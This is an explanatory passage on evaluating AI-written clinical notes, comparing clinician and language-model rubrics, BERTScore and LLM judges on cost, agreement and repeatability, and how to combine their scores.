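Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested the method on notes that an AI system writes from recordings of doctors' visits. Twenty clinicians wrote the rubrics for 823 cases. The researchers accepted a rubric only if it consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite, and about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. The accepted rubrics separate good notes from bad ones very well, but partly because the researchers had discarded those that didn't.

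A rubric written by a clinician cost about $29.50, and one written by a language model about $0.02. On the three latest versions of the system, language-model rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric on the ranking of notes (τ of 0.42 to 0.46) about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43). On the four earlier versions, agreement between clinicians' rubrics was higher, at 0.47 to 0.57. It fell when the notes improved, because good notes are hard to rank. This drop is part of the reason the language-model rubrics caught up.

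The company that makes the system funded the study, which covers notes rather than answers to patients. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physician disagreements from HealthBench, which applies rubrics to chatbot replies. Shah and colleagues' rubrics only award points, so a dangerous addition lowers the score only if a rubric item covers it.

### What a fixed score still offers

A BERTScore doesn't change unless someone changes the settings, so a team that records its encoder, layer and software version can score new answers next year and compare them with this year's. With a commercial judge, a higher average might mean that the chatbot has improved or that the provider has updated the judge. The team could find out by having the new judge rate the old answers again, but it would have to pay for the extra ratings.

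Rubrics and judges can also be fairly repeatable. When Shah and colleagues scored the same note twice with the same clinician's rubric, the two scores were usually identical, although about one pair in 20 differed by eight points or more. BERTScore would give the same score both times, but this is only an advantage if the score is accurate.

BERTScore's low cost matters most during development, when a team can run it after every change and pay for a language-model judge only when the score moves sharply or a new version is nearly ready. A sudden drop might reveal blank answers or replies in the wrong language, but a steady score would not show that the advice is still safe.

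Combining a language-model judge's score with BERTScore may help when the judge is weak. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.30 with clinicians' ratings, and the two have a correlation of 0.40 with each other. Their best weighted average would have a correlation of 0.36 with clinicians' ratings. If the judge's correlation with clinicians' ratings were 0.60 and BERTScore's were 0.40, the best average would reach only 0.62. To find the right weights, a team would need clinicians to rate a sample of its own answers. Those ratings would also show whether BERTScore adds anything to the judge.
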